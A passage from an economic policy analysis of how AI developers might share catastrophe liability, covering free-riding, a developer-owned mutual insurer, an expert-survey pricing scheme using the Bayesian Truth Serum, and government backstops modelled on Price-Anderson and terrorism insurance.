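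If the four rivals acted together, they would pay for another $2.9 million of safety work at the weak developer, provided the developer kept up its own spending. This would cut the chance of an accident to about 0.1 per cent and the rivals' combined expected loss from $19 million to $1 million. A rival acting alone would pay for only $1.6 million of work, leaving the chance at 0.4 per cent. Beyond that point, another dollar of safety work would reduce its own expected loss by less than a dollar, although it would reduce the four rivals' combined loss by almost $4. Each rival would also prefer that one of the others paid.

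Free-riding also threatens agreements about the developers' own precautions. Suppose each of the five has $200 million, so that together they can just pay for one accident. Without an agreement, each spends $3.0 million on care and expects to lose $5.0 million, $4.0 million of it from accidents at the other four. If they all spent $4.6 million, each would bear a total of $5.6 million instead of $8.0 million. But a developer that secretly went back to spending $3.0 million would save $0.8 million, so the agreement would fail unless the others could detect and punish cheating.

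AI developers may find it harder than reactor owners did to insure and inspect one another. They compete for the same customers, and letting a rival inspect their safety work could expose trade secrets. Friedman offers large American law firms as a counterexample, since they compete but still insure one another through jointly owned insurers. That shows rivals can share a risk, but a law firm's mistakes usually hurt its own clients, who can take their business elsewhere.

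Developers might also cooperate in ways that harm the public. Friedman would consider exempting their safety agreements from competition law. An agreement to delay a new model could make everyone safer, but it could also keep prices up, and outsiders would struggle to tell which purpose it served. Safety would also give developers a good excuse to keep newcomers out. After an accident, each developer could lose up to $237.5 million if the failed firm's defence did not succeed, so each would have a strong reason to help that firm hide evidence.

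Friedman wants riskier developers to pay a larger share. He suggests estimating risk from a developer's computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. This formula would do more to discourage growth than to encourage care, because a developer that doubled its safety research would owe as much as before.

Friedman also sees reasons to let the sharing start before the responsible developer is ruined, for example if it is close to a breakthrough in safety. That would weaken the developer's motive to take care, just as a legal cap on damages does. He suggests treating the others' payments as a loan that the responsible developer must repay, which would restore the motive to the extent that it could repay.

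An industry can also cover only a limited loss. In the earlier comparison, Alphabet, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral had a combined share value of about $4.6 trillion. Even if their shares kept that value after a disaster, which is very unlikely, a loss as large as the pandemic's $16 trillion would leave more than $11 trillion unpaid.

### A mutual insurer

Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, for the leading AI developers. It would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research. They think courts are too slow and poorly equipped to do this, since most cases end in a settlement between lawyers instead of an expert investigation.

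Dattani and Kvist have a commercial interest. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, profiled them as co-founders of the insurance start-up where Trout works. The company also maintains a safety standard for AI agents. A mutual owned by the developers might not buy anything from the company, but demand for insurance standards and audits would probably grow.

In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist cite as a precedent the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. It encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment. Their more recent precedent is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by nuclear power companies.

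A mutual would make it easier to enforce an agreement among the five developers with $200 million each. Its contract could give it the right to inspect them, and a penalty of more than $0.8 million would make secret cuts in care unprofitable if the mutual always caught them. Members would also need to set aside less money. If each of five members put in $4 billion, any one of them could draw on $20 billion. But the same flaw might cause accidents at several members at once, and the pool would cover only one $20 billion loss.

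The nuclear mutual is a limited precedent for insuring harm to strangers. Its required cover pays for stabilising and decontaminating a member's own site after an accident, and members already want to prevent those losses. When losses fall on strangers, the members who control the insurer save money if victims lose in court. A mutual covering such losses would therefore need strong liability law behind it, and probably a regulator. The nuclear industry has both, and the law requires reactor owners to buy the cover.

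### A government insurer that surveys experts

Trout (2024) suggests that the government cover losses that no private insurer will take and charge developers for the coverage. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run, based on the probability and cost of various disasters. A government agency would estimate the costs, and the probabilities would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers.

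The developers know the most about the danger but have a reason to understate it. To address this, Trout proposes the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

Honesty is rewarded because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. For example, if the question is whether a model has more than a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, experts who believe it does might expect 40 per cent of the group to say yes, while those who don't might expect only 15 per cent.

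An expert who believes the answer is yes therefore expects 40 per cent of the group to say yes but the average prediction to be only about 22 per cent, because most people will be doubters who predict 15 per cent. Yes should be surprisingly common, so it is that expert's best answer. A doubter expects 15 per cent to say yes and an average prediction of about 17 per cent, so the doubter expects to do better by saying no. Both averages are geometric, as in Prelec's method. Each expert expects to earn the most by telling the truth, as long as most of the others do.

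A developer could still gain more from a lower fee than from the survey payment. Trout would either greatly raise the payment or ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee, so that lying could lower only its competitors' fees. Most respondents would be independent experts, and developers that colluded would face heavy fines.

The method rewards experts for giving their honest opinions, but those opinions may be wrong. If nearly all the experts underestimated a danger, they would still be paid for their estimates, and the fee would be too low. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

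The fee may also have the same fault as the old nuclear fees. Trout recommends basing it on computing power, and his sample survey question is about the chance of a disaster from a model trained with a given amount. Unless the survey also covered each developer's precautions, a developer could lower its fee by training a smaller model but not by training the same model more carefully.

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, using a formula that gives more public money to projects that more developers support. The formula adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum to get the project's total funding. In the earlier example, a $3 million safety technique was worth $1 million to each of five developers, so none would pay for it alone. If each contributes $120,000, the government adds the remaining $2.4 million. But a single developer could get the same top-up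 by contributing under five names, so the government would have to verify contributors' identities.

### A federal backstop for AI

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop for AI like Price-Anderson. Each company would bear roughly the first $500 million, an industry pool in the low tens of billions would come next, and the federal government would pay above that. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI systems, sponsored the research.

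The main argument for a backstop is that insurers may pull back after a disaster. The attacks of September 2001 cost insurers more than $40 billion, and they restricted terrorism cover until governments stepped in, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Airlines and builders whose loans required that cover could not get it. Trout and colleagues think an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy trillions if it made insurers pull back in a similar way.

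If the industry pool held $20 billion, the government would pay $79.5 billion toward the $100 billion disaster. The first layer, $500 million, is also small for the largest developers. Anthropic has about $210 billion on hand, roughly 400 times that amount. If the backstop limited Anthropic's liability to $500 million plus a share of the pool, the government would be protecting a company that could have paid for the entire disaster itself.

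CSIS would delay the backstop until a national database of AI incidents gives Congress data to base it on. The law would also have to specify which failures count and who decides. The drugmaker Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether a war exclusion applied to $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack. They settled in 2024, the day before a hearing at New Jersey's highest court.

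A government promise to pay can change behaviour even if nobody ever collects on it. Savings-and-loan depositors ignored the risks their thrifts took because they trusted the government to repay them. This weakens CSIS's argument that the backstop will cost nothing if private insurance turns out to be enough and the backstop never pays out.

The federal terrorism insurance programme, which Congress created in 2002, shows how a government backstop can act as a subsidy. An insurer first pays losses equal to 20 per cent of its annual premiums for the covered kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80 per cent of the rest, up to a limit of $100 billion a year for the whole programme. It charges insurers nothing in advance, but it can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on commercial policyholders, regardless of how careful they were. Trout and colleagues call the programme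 a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard. A similar subsidy could do more harm in AI, because developers can do much more to prevent accidents with their own models than office owners can do to prevent terrorist attacks.

### Whether a backstop prices the harm

A backstop's terms determine whether the operator or the public pays for the danger the operator creates. The table shows what happens if the government covers whatever the operator with $50 million in the running example does not pay. Amounts are in millions of dollars. The operator pays any fee out of its revenue, so its $50 million stays at risk.

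| Terms of the backstop | Care | Accident probability | Care plus expected harm | Operator's expected cost | Expected cost to taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, operator loses its 50 first | 1.6 | 2% | 21.6 | 2.6 | 19 |
| Free, operator pays at most 10 | 0 | 10% | 100 | 1.0 | 99 |
| Fixed fee of 19 | 1.6 | 2% | 21.6 | 21.6 | 0 |
| Fee that falls as care rises | 4.6 | 0.1% | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0 |

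A free backstop that starts only after the operator is ruined does not change how careful the operator is. It moves $19 million of expected losses from victims to taxpayers, which may be fairer. Limiting what the operator pays makes accidents five times as likely. A fixed fee lets taxpayers break even and leads the operator to give up projects worth less than $21.6 million, but it does not make the operator more careful. Only a fee that varies with the operator's care prices the harm properly, and the government can charge it only if it can tell how careful the operator is.

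The terrorism programme is closest to the free backstops. Price-Anderson makes the industry pay for much of the harm but hardly distinguishes between careful and careless owners, and it leaves any cost above $16.3 billion to victims or Congress. The AI backstop that CSIS proposes could fall anywhere in the table, because its effect on care depends on how the industry pool divides the cost and whether the government charges for its layer of cover.

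The best argument for charging a fee is that the government already provides a free backstop. Trout points out that the government cannot credibly promise to let a vital industry fail or to refuse help to disaster victims. If developers expect a rescue anyway, an explicit backstop with a fixed fee could recover some of the cost, and a risk-based fee could also make them more careful.

Trout also notes that neither a government nor a developer could pay for human extinction. A fee could still reduce the danger, because developers would pay it before training a model, even if nobody could pay for the damage afterwards.
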